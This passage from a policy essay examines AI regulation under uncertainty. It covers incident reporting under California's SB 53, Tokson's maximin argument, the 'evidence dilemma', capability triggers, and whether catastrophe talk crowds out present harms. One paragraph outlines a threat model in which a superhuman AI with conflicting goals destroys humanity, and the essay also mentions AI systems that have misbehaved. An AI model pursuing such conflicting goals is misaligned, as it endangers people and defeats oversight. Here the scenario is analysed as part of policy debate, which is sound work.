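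Developers may object that the paperwork would be a burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it, including the risk assessments. Process rules can still become expensive, as they did under NEPA, where environmental impact statements grew to thousands of pages partly because a gap could stop a project. SB 53 avoids most of this danger because a gap leads to a fine rather than a halt.

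Another objection to collecting evidence is that it will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. This is sound when the evidence is complete, but a count of incidents can mislead without the number of tasks the models performed. A reporting law should therefore require both figures.

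Better evidence also has to reach people who can use it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them. Confidentiality may encourage frank reporting and protect security, but it will also keep independent researchers from learning much about why a particular model failed.

### Acting without a number

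Collecting evidence takes time, so a government may have to decide before it can reliably estimate the probability of harm. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that it can still act. Governments have responded to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise estimates of the risks. Tokson also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, arguing that this principle would invalidate much of existing law.

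Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe by dividing it into steps. They can ask how likely it is that someone will build AI far more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it will then destroy us. Each step has partial precedents, such as chess programs that beat every human, AI systems that have misbehaved, and invasive species that have wiped out native ones.

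This is better than a single guess because critics can dispute each step separately, but it removes little of the uncertainty. If someone gives each of the three steps a 20% to 60% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of extinction ranges from 0.8% to about 22%. The result also depends on which precedents they choose, such as people breeding dogs or exterminating dodos, and neither of these shows how an AI system would behave.

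Tokson recommends that decisions under this much uncertainty follow maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the worst result of strict safety testing is ten years of slower economic growth, and the worst result of having no rules is extinction. A regulator following maximin would choose the testing, however unlikely extinction is.

The choice under maximin depends on which outcomes people include. If slower AI progress could leave the world without a cure for a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, both policies have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot choose between them. Sunstein made the same objection to strong precaution. Tokson avoids absurd results by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks of catastrophe, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough probability. He also accepts that the expected benefits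 of AI could make a particular regulation unjustified.

He argues convincingly that policymakers need not wait for a precise figure. His claim that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad is less well supported. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between about 38% and 51% gave an answer that high, depending on how the question was worded. Maximin also doesn't show how strict a law should be, because a complete ban on advanced AI might have an even better worst outcome than safety testing.

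### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. The report mentions two approaches that may help. Governments or companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence of risk appears, or developers can be responsible for providing evidence of safety before they release a model.

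Agreeing on a trigger in advance makes it harder for either side to change its demands after seeing the results. For example, a law could require stronger security for any model that helps novices complete a specified step towards a biological weapon in more than 5% of trials. Legislators who disagree about the probability of a biological attack might still agree on that test.

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a dangerous capability is likely to cause harm six months after testers detect it, but the necessary safeguards take 18 months to build. Work on the safeguards would have to begin a year before testers could detect the capability, so the trigger would have to be a forecast. Anthropic's threshold allows for this by including expected progress.

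Slow legislation causes the same problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If AI models now improve twice as fast as they used to, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. In the meantime, the government would depend heavily on the emergency power, which it could use only when the danger is most urgent.

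### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think attention to future AI disasters is itself harmful. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. Police have arrested innocent people because of faulty face recognition, and biased software has affected decisions about jobs and welfare. These harms have identifiable victims, and legislators have limited time. Companies may also prefer to discuss a distant catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful and costs less than compensating people now.

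Some evidence suggests that the public can worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms from AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People who read about existential risks from AI became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments did not measure how legislators divide their time, where the two issues are more likely to compete.

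The laws partly support the critics. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination and wrongful arrests, however many people they affect, and injuries spread over many small incidents. But the law leaves other legislation on those harms in place. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws on catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, it would have preserved the states' authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

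Demanding more evidence of future catastrophes would not necessarily help the victims of present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who dismissed regulation of AI discrimination because there had not been "massive evidence" of a problem. Victims of a biased hiring program often do not know why they were rejected, and the company running it has the records. They need access to evidence for much the same reason as people who fear a catastrophe. A law requiring companies to report serious failures of any kind, along with how often they used the system, would help both groups.
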